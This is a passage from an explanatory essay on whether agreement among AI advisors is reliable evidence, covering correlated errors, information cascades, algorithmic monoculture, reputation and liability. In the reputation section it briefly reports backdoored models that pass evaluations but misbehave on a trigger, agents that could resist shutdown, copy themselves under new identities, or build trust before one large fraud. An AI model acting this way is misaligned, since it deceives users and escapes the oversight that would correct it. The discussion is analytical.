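| 10 | Over 99.99% | 80.9% |

When advisors sometimes share a single draw, so that they are all right or all wrong together, unanimity among ten is weaker evidence than unanimity among three. If ten independent advisors are each right 80% of the time, at least one will be wrong in about 89% of cases. When all ten agree, the most likely explanation is that they shared a draw, which makes their answer only as reliable as one advisor's.

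Sharing draws also removes most of the advantage of a unanimous answer over a split vote. When the three advisors divide two to one, the majority is right 80% of the time, whether or not they share draws on other questions. When advisors with shared draws are unanimous, they are right only about three percentage points more often.

### Whether agreement between dependent sources is evidence

Two philosophers argue that Goldman generalizes too far from the example of the guru and his blind followers. In *When Experts Disagree* (2006), David Coady points out that a follower may have good reasons for choosing one expert over another. In *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), Jennifer Lackey argues that people who get a belief from someone else can still watch for signs that it is false, and that their agreement should count if they do.

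Each position can be tested on the example of the three advisors. Goldman's ratio is how often a second advisor agrees when the first is right, divided by how often the second agrees when the first is wrong. For independent advisors it is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. With draws shared on 70% of questions it is 94% divided by 76%, or about 1.24. It would fall to 1, as it does for the guru's followers, only if the advisors shared every draw. Goldman's test therefore correctly implies here that agreement between partly dependent advisors is some evidence, but weak.

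To test Coady's point, suppose that an advisor's followers always repeat what the advisor tells them. The advisor is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right 70% of the time. A client who cannot tell which should expect the advice to be right 80% of the time. Now suppose that a potential follower has looked into the advisor's past and is three times as likely to follow a good advisor as a poor one. Learning that this person follows the advisor raises the chance that the advisor is good to 75%, and the expected accuracy to 85%. The follower's agreement is therefore evidence that the answer is right, even though the follower knows nothing about the question itself. Coady is right about this kind of case, but the benefit is limited. However many followers the advisor attracts, their choice cannot make the answer more than 90% reliable, because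 even a good advisor is right only 90% of the time.

To model Lackey's point, suppose that on the 70% of questions with a shared draw, the second and third advisors each check the answer before repeating it. Each catches half of the wrong answers, independently of the other, and never rejects a right one. Unanimous answers are then right 95% of the time instead of 83%. If both advisors catch the same mistakes, unanimous answers are right 91% of the time. Checking therefore restores much of the value of agreement, and more of it when the checks are independent.

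Goldman's ratio can account for both objections, since a careful follower is less likely to agree when the source is wrong. The remaining disagreement is largely about how often real followers choose and check carefully. Coady's argument might apply to people who choose a popular AI model because it has served them well, but it gives little reason to trust an answer because two models that merely learned from the same text agree on it. Lackey's argument applies to a second model that examines the first one's answer, if it can detect mistakes it might have made itself.

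### Why good panels still look divided

Anyone who consults several advisors will also see disagreement, even if the advisors are excellent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often this happens when the advisors are independent and equally accurate. They count a panel as visibly divided if at least two advisors take each side, because a lone dissenter could simply have made a mistake. If K advisors are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of a visible division is

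1 − q^(K−1)(Kp + q) − p^(K−1)(Kq + p).

With 20 advisors who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right on more than 99.999% of questions, but the advisors visibly disagree on about 61%. As the panel grows, a correct majority and visible disagreement both become almost certain. Which happens faster depends on whether each advisor's accuracy is above or below 80%.

If each advisor is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, each added advisor multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq) and the chance of a nearly unanimous panel by roughly p. The two factors are equal when p = 4q, or p = 0.8. At 80% accuracy or above, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible division. Below 80%, a visible division eventually becomes more likely as advisors are added, at 14 advisors if each is right 70% of the time and at six if each is right 60% of the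 time.

This boundary has limited practical use because it concerns accuracy on a particular question, and an AI model that scores 80% on a test may be almost certain to get some of the questions right and others wrong. People are also still right to be less confident after seeing a narrow vote. With 14 advisors who are each 70% accurate, the majority is right 94% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. Sasahara and colleagues leave the question of how people react to such splits to experiments.

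Their calculation can also help reveal shared mistakes. Three independent advisors who are each right 80% of the time should disagree on 48% of questions, whereas the three with shared draws disagree on only 14%. A panel that disagrees much less often than independent advisors would may have fewer separate opinions than members. The comparison must allow for easy questions, on which independent advisors also agree, and for possible differences in the advisors' accuracy.

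If a person asks the same AI model a question many times with fixed settings, the answers are independent draws, and the formula for visible division is exact for this panel. But the majority shows only which answer the model tends to give. If the model is wrong more often than right on that question, asking it more times makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The person cannot detect this from how the votes split, because a model that is right 30% of the time produces the same splits as one that is right 70% of the time.

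### When one accurate source beats a weaker crowd

Diversity can reduce accuracy if it means listening to worse advisors. Suppose one advisor is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, all independently. The majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, so a client would do better to ignore the weaker two. However, the majority of about 40 independent advisors, each right 60% of the time, would match the one at 90%.

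When advisors make the same mistakes, even a very large group can be less accurate than one better source. Suppose each advisor is right 80% of the time, and on 70% of questions they all give one shared answer. On the other 30% they answer independently, and a very large group will almost always have a correct majority. On the shared questions the group is still wrong 20% of the time, so its overall accuracy cannot exceed 86%. A single source that is right 90% of the time is therefore more accurate than a group of any size. In this simple model, if r is the proportion of questions with a shared answer, one source is better than every such group when its error rate is lower than r times each advisor's error rate. Here the source's 10% error rate is lower than 0.7 × 20%, which is 14%. If r were 0.3, the threshold would fall to 6%, and a large enough group would be more accurate than the source.

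This comparison supports using one excellent AI model rather than several mediocre ones, especially when the mediocre ones share many mistakes. But it covers only average accuracy. If everyone relies on the source that is 90% accurate, they are all wrong on the same 10% of questions, and nobody has the right answer and can raise a doubt. That matters little for film recommendations but a great deal when errors add up, as they did when thousands of institutions tried to sell the same securities at once.

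### How a shared AI signal spreads through a crowd

People could compensate for a shared mistake by forming their own views and then comparing them. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted a standard economic theory of information cascades to examine what happens when people can see both an AI system's verdict and each other's. In an information cascade, people sensibly copy those before them and so stop revealing what they know themselves.

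In one model, people judge one after another whether a news story is true. Each person has a private impression and sees all earlier judgements, and everyone sees the same AI verdict. Suppose private impressions are right 70% of the time and the AI verdict is right 85% of the time. If the first person thinks the story is false but the AI verdict is "true", a rational person follows the AI because its verdict is stronger evidence. The second person knows that the first would have followed the AI whatever their own impression was, so the first judgement adds no information. That leaves the second person with their own impression and the stronger AI verdict, so they follow the AI too, as does everyone after them.

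The crowd is then right exactly as often as the AI, even though each person has made the best choice available. An observer who sees a thousand matching judgements might mistake them for a thousand independent opinions, when the only evidence behind them is one AI verdict.

If the AI is less accurate than one person's impression, early judgements reveal what people think and can overturn a wrong verdict before copying begins. When each person's impression is right 70% of the time, the crowd ends up right about 62% of the time when the AI is wrong, whereas it would never be right if everyone followed the AI. But the crowd also abandons some correct verdicts, so it ends up right only 89% of the time when the AI is right. Lu and colleagues calculated that this crowd does better by following the AI from the start only if the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time.

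People decide whether to follow the AI based on how accurate they believe it is, but whether they should follow it depends on its true accuracy. In a simulation with an AI that was right only 55% of the time, crowds that trusted it too much did worse than crowds with no AI. Real people vary more than the theory assumes. Lu and colleagues fitted the theory to an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of news judgements and found that the average participant gave the AI verdict about half the weight of their own impression. About a fifth gave it at least equal weight, which is enough to start a cascade.

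The researchers also simulated giving each person a separate AI verdict, with the same accuracy as before but independent errors. In each crowd of 60 people, 60% gave the AI too little weight and 40% gave it too much. When the AI was right 85% of the time, the share of crowds that settled on the right answer rose from 85% to 99%. When the AI was right 60% of the time, the share rose from 77% to 88%. Calling in an expert whenever a crowd was slow to agree worked less well, because people who trusted the AI too much agreed quickly even when it was wrong.

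These gains are close to the best that diversification could achieve, because the simulation assumes fully independent verdicts. Giving people models from different providers would help less if the models make the same mistakes, and showing them several copies of one model would help very little. The theory also assumes that people's private impressions are independent of each other and of the AI. This assumption is less plausible if people learned about the subject from an AI.

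### When users of the same advisor compete

A shared advisor can make competing users worse off even if it is more accurate than the advisors they would otherwise use. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) for two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or buy a more accurate ranking from an algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

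If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second must take the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own recruiter instead, it would get the recruiter's first choice, unless the other firm had already hired that candidate. If the two rankings were equally accurate, the recruiter's first choice would be better on average, because it comes from a separate assessment of the candidates.

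As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or a recruiter. At that point, both firms would still be better off if both used recruiters, because a rival with a recruiter's less accurate ranking more often leaves the best candidate behind. If the algorithm then becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm will prefer it whatever the other does, and both will end up with weaker hires than if neither had used it. This can happen without any breakdown or unusual event. The effect disappears if the algorithm becomes nearly perfect, because the two firms then hire the two best candidates.

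The loss from such choices has a limit. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied a more general model with any number of firms and sources of advice. They proved that the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice as much as the one that self-interested firms reach. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) They call the result reassuring, although it allows firms to lose up to half the possible value. The proof assumes that every ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If rankings are systematically biased, the limit weakens as the bias grows, and a strong enough bias removes it.

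*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) analyses a market with many firms and applicants and a fixed number of jobs. When firms evaluate applicants independently, an applicant needs only one sufficiently high score to get a job. With many firms, the best applicants are almost certain to get such a score somewhere, and they fill almost all the jobs. When all firms use the same algorithm, they all make the same mistakes, so some strong applicants get no job and weaker ones are hired instead.

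But applicants are better off on average with the shared algorithm. The number of jobs is the same either way, and an applicant it scores highly gets offers from every firm and can accept the best one. The applicants who lose are mainly strong ones whom independent firms would almost certainly have hired. Peng and Garg also found that sending many applications is much less of an advantage under a shared algorithm, which helps applicants who can send only a few.

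Firms benefit from evaluating applicants independently if very large errors are rare. If some scores are wildly wrong, the highest of an applicant's many scores is a poor measure of the applicant's quality, and Peng and Garg showed in later work that hiring by independent firms can become almost random.

These results matter most for advice about scarce things, such as jobs, homes and investments. Good advice about a bad back, by contrast, is just as useful to a patient when other patients follow it too. Even in competitive markets, the case against a shared advisor is inconclusive. Hedden and Raghavan (2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*) point out that the theories above compare a shared algorithm with fully independent firms, although human recruiters also make correlated errors. For example, many overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Raghavan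 co-wrote the 2021 result, but he and Hedden conclude that critics have exaggerated the dangers.

Hedden and Raghavan also propose keeping the benefits of diversity in a single algorithm by having it average the judgements of many different ones. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined algorithm led to better hires than separate algorithms did, and separate algorithms led to better hires than an ordinary shared one. The combined algorithm did best because it used every available estimate in every decision, whereas each separate firm used only its own. They acknowledge that it may be too expensive to build, since someone must still collect all the different information. It would also need a continuing supply of independent judgements, which firms may stop producing once they can all buy the combined algorithm.

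## Theories of reputation and accountability applied to AI advisors

The results on shared mistakes mostly assume that advisors try to give good advice. To explain why a self-interested advisor would try, economists use the theory of repeated games, in which people deal with each other many times and remember what happened. Philosophers and lawyers have asked whom to hold responsible when an advisor fails anyway.

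### When honesty pays

Suppose an advisor can make a one-time gain by giving bad advice, perhaps by recommending a product that pays a secret commission. Honesty pays if

gain ≤ chance of detection × share of customers who would leave × value of future business.

Suppose honest advice earns a profit of 1 per period and bad advice brings a gain of 10. The advisor values a profit next period at 95% of the same profit now, so its discount factor is 0.95. Future business is then worth 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + ... = 19, which is more than the gain from bad advice.

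If the chance of detection is 80% and 90% of customers would then leave, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.9 × 19, or 13.7, so honest advice is more profitable. If both figures are 30%, the expected loss falls to 1.7 and bad advice is more profitable. The two are equally profitable when the product of the two percentages is about 53%.

The discount factor and the delay before customers leave matter as much as the chance of detection. With a discount factor of 0.9, future business is worth only 9, so even certain detection and the loss of every customer would not outweigh a gain of 10. In the favourable case above, if customers find out and leave seven periods later, the expected loss falls to 9.6 and bad advice becomes profitable.

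The same condition covers carelessness, where the gain is the money an advisor saves by not checking. This is usually the better way to apply it to AI, because most bad AI advice is unintentional.

### How AI changes each part of the calculation

A provider can gain from practices that allow bad advice, such as skipping expensive tests or letting a model flatter users so that they keep coming back. Bad advice is hard to detect because conversations are private and the harm may appear years later. Tests can also miss bad behavior. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites experiments on models that behaved well in evaluations but misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared, even after safety training meant to prevent this.

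Customers will leave only if they have a better alternative. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that most of the AI agents it listed relied on just three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A customer who switches products may therefore end up using the same model.

Correlated errors reduce departures further, because customers have little reason to switch to a rival that would have given the same bad advice. Suppose that a rival would have done better in 30% of cases, and that 90% of customers leave in those cases and none leave otherwise. With an 80% chance of detection, the expected loss falls from 13.7 to 4.1.

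More rivals would not necessarily help, because competition also lowers profits. If the profit in the example falls to 0.5 per period, future business is worth 9.5, which is less than the gain from bad advice. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler showed in 1981 that customers may have to pay more than a good service costs to produce, so that the seller has future profits to lose.

With AI, the provider, not the model, stands to gain or lose future business. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt points out that AI agents do not by default value money, freedom or a good name, so it is unclear how fines, prison or disgrace could deter them. Giving them these motives could backfire, because an agent that valued its own money might put it ahead of its user's interests, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

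Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which someone tells an agent that it has been punished for misconduct. The agent may apologise and promise to reform, but the lesson disappears when the conversation resets. A provider can make the lesson last by retraining the model. For a loss of reputation to lead to that correction, though, the provider must notice it is losing customers, work out which behaviour drove them away and correct it without creating a new fault.

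### When a new model keeps the old name

A good record is useful only if it belongs to the advisor the customer is about to consult. Hu and colleagues argue that the records of AI agents often don't meet this condition. An agent combines a model with written instructions, tools, stored memory and other software, and its operator can change any of these without changing the agent's name. Providers also update models without notice, and the old ratings stay in place.

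Hu and colleagues list eight conditions that reputation needs to work, and conclude that reputation cannot govern AI agents. The table applies their conditions to an agent that an unknown operator can discard and to the company behind a popular AI advisor.

| What reputation needs | A disposable AI agent | The provider of a popular AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| An identity that lasts | No | Yes |
| Past behaviour that predicts future behaviour | Only until the operator changes something | Partly, because new models replace old ones |
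| Repeated dealings with the same party | Often not | Yes |
| Lasting records on both sides | Weak, because the operator can erase the agent's memory | Partly, because the public cannot see most conversations |
| Behaviour that others can observe | Partly | Partly |
| Pain from a bad reputation | No | Yes, through lost business |
| A high cost of starting again under a new name | No | Yes |
| Others who learn from the punishment | Not the agents themselves | Yes, rival providers can |

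The argument is therefore much stronger against disposable agents than against large providers. A provider's reputation has two main weaknesses: outsiders see little of the advice, and an old model's record may not apply to the new one. User ratings might not help much with the first weakness. Hu and colleagues note that about 95% of the listings on one large rental platform receive near-top ratings, so people can learn little from ratings even about human hosts.

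When a provider releases a new model under an existing name, people trust it because of the old model's record. Someone who has had two good years with an AI advisor may be consulting a model that came out last week. The provider can also blame a scandal on the old model and keep its customers. But the provider also has a reason to be careful when it replaces a model, because a bad new one could damage a name that took years to build.

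In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues write that AI agents lack the "identity friction" on which human accountability depends. People cannot easily change their faces or replace everyone who knows them. An agent facing punishment could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a "phoenix company" abandon one firm and its debts to start another. According to Hu and colleagues, an agent could also build a good record in hours by completing many small tasks honestly, then exploit that record to commit one large fraud.

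The economists Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied the same problem in online markets in 2001. When anyone can easily take a new name, people can protect themselves only by distrusting all newcomers, including honest ones. But Leibo and colleagues observe that the large models underneath most agents are expensive to train and come from a few identifiable companies. If one of these companies were disgraced, it could not easily return under another name and keep its users and computers.

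### Whether a large provider has more to lose

A provider with one brand and hundreds of millions of users has far more to lose than any single professional, as people often say in reply to worries about reputation, but it may also have far more to gain. If bad advice goes to every user, the gain and the expected loss both grow in proportion to the number of users. With the unfavourable figures above, the provider gains 10 per user and expects to lose 1.7, whether it has a thousand users or 500 million.

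Size does help when a mistake affects only some users but the news reaches everyone. If 1% of users receive the bad advice, the gain averages 0.1 across all users, while the expected loss is still 1.7. With these figures, the gain exceeds the expected loss only if the bad advice goes to more than about 17% of users. Reputation could therefore protect a small group of users well even when it does little to prevent a fault that affects everyone.

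Having many users also makes an advisor's mistakes more likely to be detected. Suppose each affected user has a one-in-a-million chance of recognising a mistake and making it public. The mistake would then have a 0.1% chance of becoming public if it affected 1,000 people, and would almost certainly become public if it affected 100 million. But many harms cannot be recognised from a single case. Advice that raised the risk of an illness from 1% to 2% would make an extra million people ill among 100 million users, and none of them could tell from their own experience that the advice had caused their illness.

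A better reputation can also increase the temptation to abuse it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent whose reputation determines how much business customers entrust to it. In the paper's basic example, the agent can either earn a 6% fee on that business each period or take 70% of it once and start again with almost no reputation.

When reputations change very slowly, the discount factor determines whether a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. At 0.9, all the fees from now on are worth 60% of one period's business, which is less than the 70% the agent could take, so the temptation grows with the agent's reputation. At 0.95, the fees are worth 120%, so the temptation shrinks as reputation improves. Even when the temptation grows, cheating is not always worthwhile, because an agent that cheats must also pay to re-enter the market and rebuild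 its business.

Gatta and colleagues also found that cheating is more attractive if the agent can keep its name and part of its good record afterwards. A lasting identity therefore keeps an advisor honest only if misconduct would destroy much of its reputation. This weakens the case for relying on big brands, since a company may keep most of its customers after a scandal.

One possible safeguard is to make agents put down a deposit that they would forfeit for cheating. In one set of simulations, a larger deposit generally left fewer situations in which cheating was profitable. But it also made honest work more expensive, so honest agents put less effort into quality.

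The model was designed for agents that handle other people's money, and an AI advisor that only answers questions has no deposits to steal. The nearest equivalent to theft would be for its provider to secretly sell influence over users, for example by taking payments to recommend certain products. The provider of the most trusted advisor could charge the most for this.

A large provider's reputation should be a good safeguard against mistakes that individual users can recognise, especially if rivals do not make them. It is a poor safeguard against harms that appear only in statistics, or that users would suffer with any provider.

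### How human advisors may respond to AI

AI may also change the advice people get from human advisors. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor whose client may also consult an AI. The advisor can ask the same AI the question to see what the client would hear, but does not know whether the client will ask it.

Suppose a pension adviser wants a client to save $1,000 a month. The client's own first guess is also $1,000, but an AI would recommend $800. The client gives equal weight to the adviser and to their own guess, and would give the AI twice as much weight as either. If there is a 50% chance that the client will ask the AI, the adviser does best by recommending $1,080. The client then saves $1,040 without the AI or $920 with it. If the client were certain to ask the AI, the adviser would recommend $1,400 and the client would save exactly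 $1,000.

So the adviser's recommendation becomes more extreme as more clients consult the AI. But the adviser's average error, measured as the squared distance from the $1,000 target, is zero when none or all of them do. With the weights in this example, the error is largest when two-thirds of clients consult the AI.

Advisors can also invest in credibility, for example by obtaining a certificate. Liu and Sinchaisri found that wider AI use makes that investment less worthwhile if the AI already brings clients close to what the advisor wants, and can make it more worthwhile if the AI moves them away from it.

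If advisors behave like this, their advice no longer reveals what they believe, and their past recommendations become a misleading guide to their judgement. They also stop being independent sources, because their advice depends on the AI's. When the AI is right and the advisor is wrong, the advisor's exaggeration reduces the benefit of asking the AI. However, the model assumes that clients take the advice at face value. Clients who suspected exaggeration would discount the advice, and professional rules may forbid an advisor to recommend $1,400 while believing the right figure is $1,000.

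### How institutions can strengthen weak reputations

Reputation may keep inspectors honest even where it is too weak to keep the advisors they inspect honest. *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Japanese villages that shared forests. Nobody could watch every villager who might take too much wood, so the villages hired "detectives" to catch and fine offenders. The detectives could have taken bribes, but there were few of them and people could see what they did, so they had reputations to protect.

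In the mathematical version, people sometimes decide whether to repay a stranger's trust and sometimes whether to contribute to an institution that monitors and punishes cheats. Both require giving something up now, and the only return is a better reputation. The difficulty of cooperation is defined as what a person gives up by being honest, divided by the expected reward for being seen to be honest. Without an institution, cooperation becomes impossible when this ratio reaches 1.

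Lie-Panis and colleagues then added an institution. Contributing to it required a third of the sacrifice that honesty did and was three times as likely to be seen. When each unit of contribution produced three units of monitoring and punishment, some cooperation survived even at a difficulty above 3. When it produced only a third of a unit, the institution made little difference. Even the efficient institution depended on having enough patient people who would give something up now for a better reputation later.

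*Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians* describes several layers of checks in aviation. Supervisors check mechanics, airline safety departments check supervisors, national authorities audit airlines, and elected officials answer for the authorities. At each higher level, there are fewer people to watch and their failures are more visible.

AI advice could have a similar structure. Hundreds of millions of users cannot test a model properly, but they might be able to tell whether a few independent testers do their work well. This fails if users cannot see the testers' mistakes or if the testers depend on the companies they judge, as the credit rating agencies showed. Lie-Panis and colleagues leave the problem of people who subvert an institution for private gain to later research.

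### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

Punishment also requires someone to hold responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could have predicted and controlled what it did. Neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can fully do this, so it may be unfair to blame either. Many AI models stop learning before the public uses them, but their providers still cannot predict every answer.

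The "problem of many hands" arises even when people could have foreseen the harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980 when writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computers. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Faulty software, missing safety locks and inadequate testing all contributed, and no one had caused the accidents alone.

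When an AI gives a patient bad advice about back surgery, both problems may occur. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the advice, and hundreds of people may have helped choose the training data, train and test the model, and write the app's instructions.

A provider that cannot predict a particular mistake can still measure how often its model makes mistakes of that kind, which narrows the responsibility gap. A drug company does not know which patients will suffer a side effect, but we still expect it to test the drug and warn people.

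The law has also long dealt with the problem of many hands by holding the company responsible. Courts can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without identifying which engineer was at fault, and can make an employer pay for harm that its staff cause at work. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, notes that one tribunal has ruled that a company cannot treat its chatbot as a separate entity.

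This objection is strong when a single provider trains the model, runs the app and has money to pay. Even then, it settles who should pay but not who can explain the mistake, because perhaps nobody at the company knows why the model gave that answer. The objection is weaker when several companies are involved. Leibo and colleagues describe agents that combine one company's model with another's additional training and a third's data, so each company can blame the others. Participants in a workshop reported in IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* warned of a "traceability crisis", in which investigators cannot link an agent's actions to any person or organisation.

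Arbel and colleagues think that holding humans liable will not be enough, even when investigators can find an agent's owner, because agents will make countless decisions that no human reviews. They therefore want AIs to run companies that could lose property as punishment. They expect this to work because an AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. Kolt's doubts about whether agents value money matter less here, since an agent could want money only as a means to other goals. But the plan still requires agents with stable, long-term goals, so it suits an agent that manages a business for years better than a chatbot that answers a question about back pain.

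An AI agent might also keep running after its owner has died, paying for its own computers with money it earns. For such cases, Leibo and colleagues suggest borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court that can't reach a ship's owners seize the ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused. But a ship is valuable and hard to replace, while an AI agent may have many identical copies. A court would have to take the agent's money or its permission to operate, and make sure a copy could not carry on under another name.

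## Measurements of whether AI models make the same mistakes

The argument that the safeguards fail depends heavily on its fourth premise, that the leading AI models tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Researchers have tested this by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. The wrong answers often match, but researchers dispute how much of this agreement is surprising. The best-known results come from models released before 2026.

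### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They used records from two public leaderboards that score models on standard tests. The leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions.

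Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that chose among them at random would match 33% of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options. Random choices among the wrong options there would match 13% of the time, but the average pair matched 42%. Every Hugging Face pair and 97.5% of the HELM pairs matched more often than chance would predict.

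Two students who have never met may pick the same wrong option more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative than the average rate of agreement. On the Hugging Face questions, the rate was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, and about 8 points higher for two with the same basic design. On HELM, the expected rate was 13.5 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points higher if they came from the same company. Someone who consults the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less independent advice than they would expect from different brands.

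Errors in the tests' answer keys could explain part of this pattern. If the key is wrong on a question, the test counts every model that finds the right answer as making the same mistake, and better models will find the right answer more often.

Some pairs of models made similar mistakes for no obvious reason. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

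They also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand. Treating the human ratings as correct, they found that the errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because a human rating that is too low makes every model's rating look too high.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a different way. Their measure is

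(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A similarity score of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree. If two independent models are each right on 80% of questions with four options, both are right on 64% of questions and both choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they agree on 65.3%. If two models with the same accuracy actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. Goel and colleagues also used the probability that each model gave to every option, so that two models don't count as completely disagreeing when both are nearly tied between the same two options but choose different ones.

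They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This supports Kim and colleagues' finding, although both teams used the Hugging Face leaderboard, so the two results are not fully independent. Neither study includes any model released in 2026.

### Models as judges and recruiters

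Companies often use one model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. When Kim and colleagues tested this arrangement, the judging model accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected right answers to questions that it got wrong.

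Choosing a judge from another company does not fully solve this. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others and found that all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. After they controlled for the judged model's accuracy, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. In one example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

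Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a model chosen at random from the 20, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none.

The 20% figure overstates the harm from shared mistakes, because some applicants were poorly qualified and good independent recruiters would have rejected them too. In a second simulation, each firm had one job to fill and applicants could choose between offers. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, as Peng and Garg had predicted in theory. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice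 as likely when all firms used the same model.

Firms made the best hires when each used one of five recent models from different companies. Their mistakes were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but the five models' greater accuracy outweighed this.

### Open-ended answers

People seldom ask for advice through multiple-choice questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or describing a product. They tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25, each of which gave 50 answers to each of 100 requests. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar two answers were, with a maximum score of 1.

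Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some models used the same words. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that this comparison makes almost any two sensible answers look alike. For example, two descriptions of an iPhone case will resemble each other more than either resembles an essay on oxygen. In the original data, they found that answers that responded to the same request with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the level that the original study had treated as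 a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

Neither team compared the models with people, which matters because people have unoriginal ideas too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, an image that goes back to the ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus. The 15 included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the pattern persists in newer models. Across 12 topics, asking for unexpected imagery reduced the share of answers that used the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers that were too hard to classify.

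Similar answers are not necessarily mistakes. Two models that explain an operation in the same words do a patient no harm. But a person who asks several models for business ideas, or for ways to resolve a dispute, may wrongly conclude that they have seen all the options.

### Forecasts of future events

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports three forecasting studies, all using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were already old models when the work appeared. Spiro asked each model for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The events came from Metaculus, a website where people forecast the answers to yes-or-no questions. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% for an event that did not happen therefore has an error of 0.7.

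The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This hardly changed when Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concluded that the models were in effect one oracle, and that their errors were three to five times as correlated as those of human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

The figure of 0.77 overstates how much the models depend on one another, because every forecaster's error on a question is calculated from the same outcome. Suppose that half of all events happen, and that two people forecast them by independently picking random numbers between 0 and 1 without reading the questions. The variance is 1/4 for the outcomes and 1/12 for each person's forecasts. The correlation of their errors is then 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75, even though their forecasts are unrelated.

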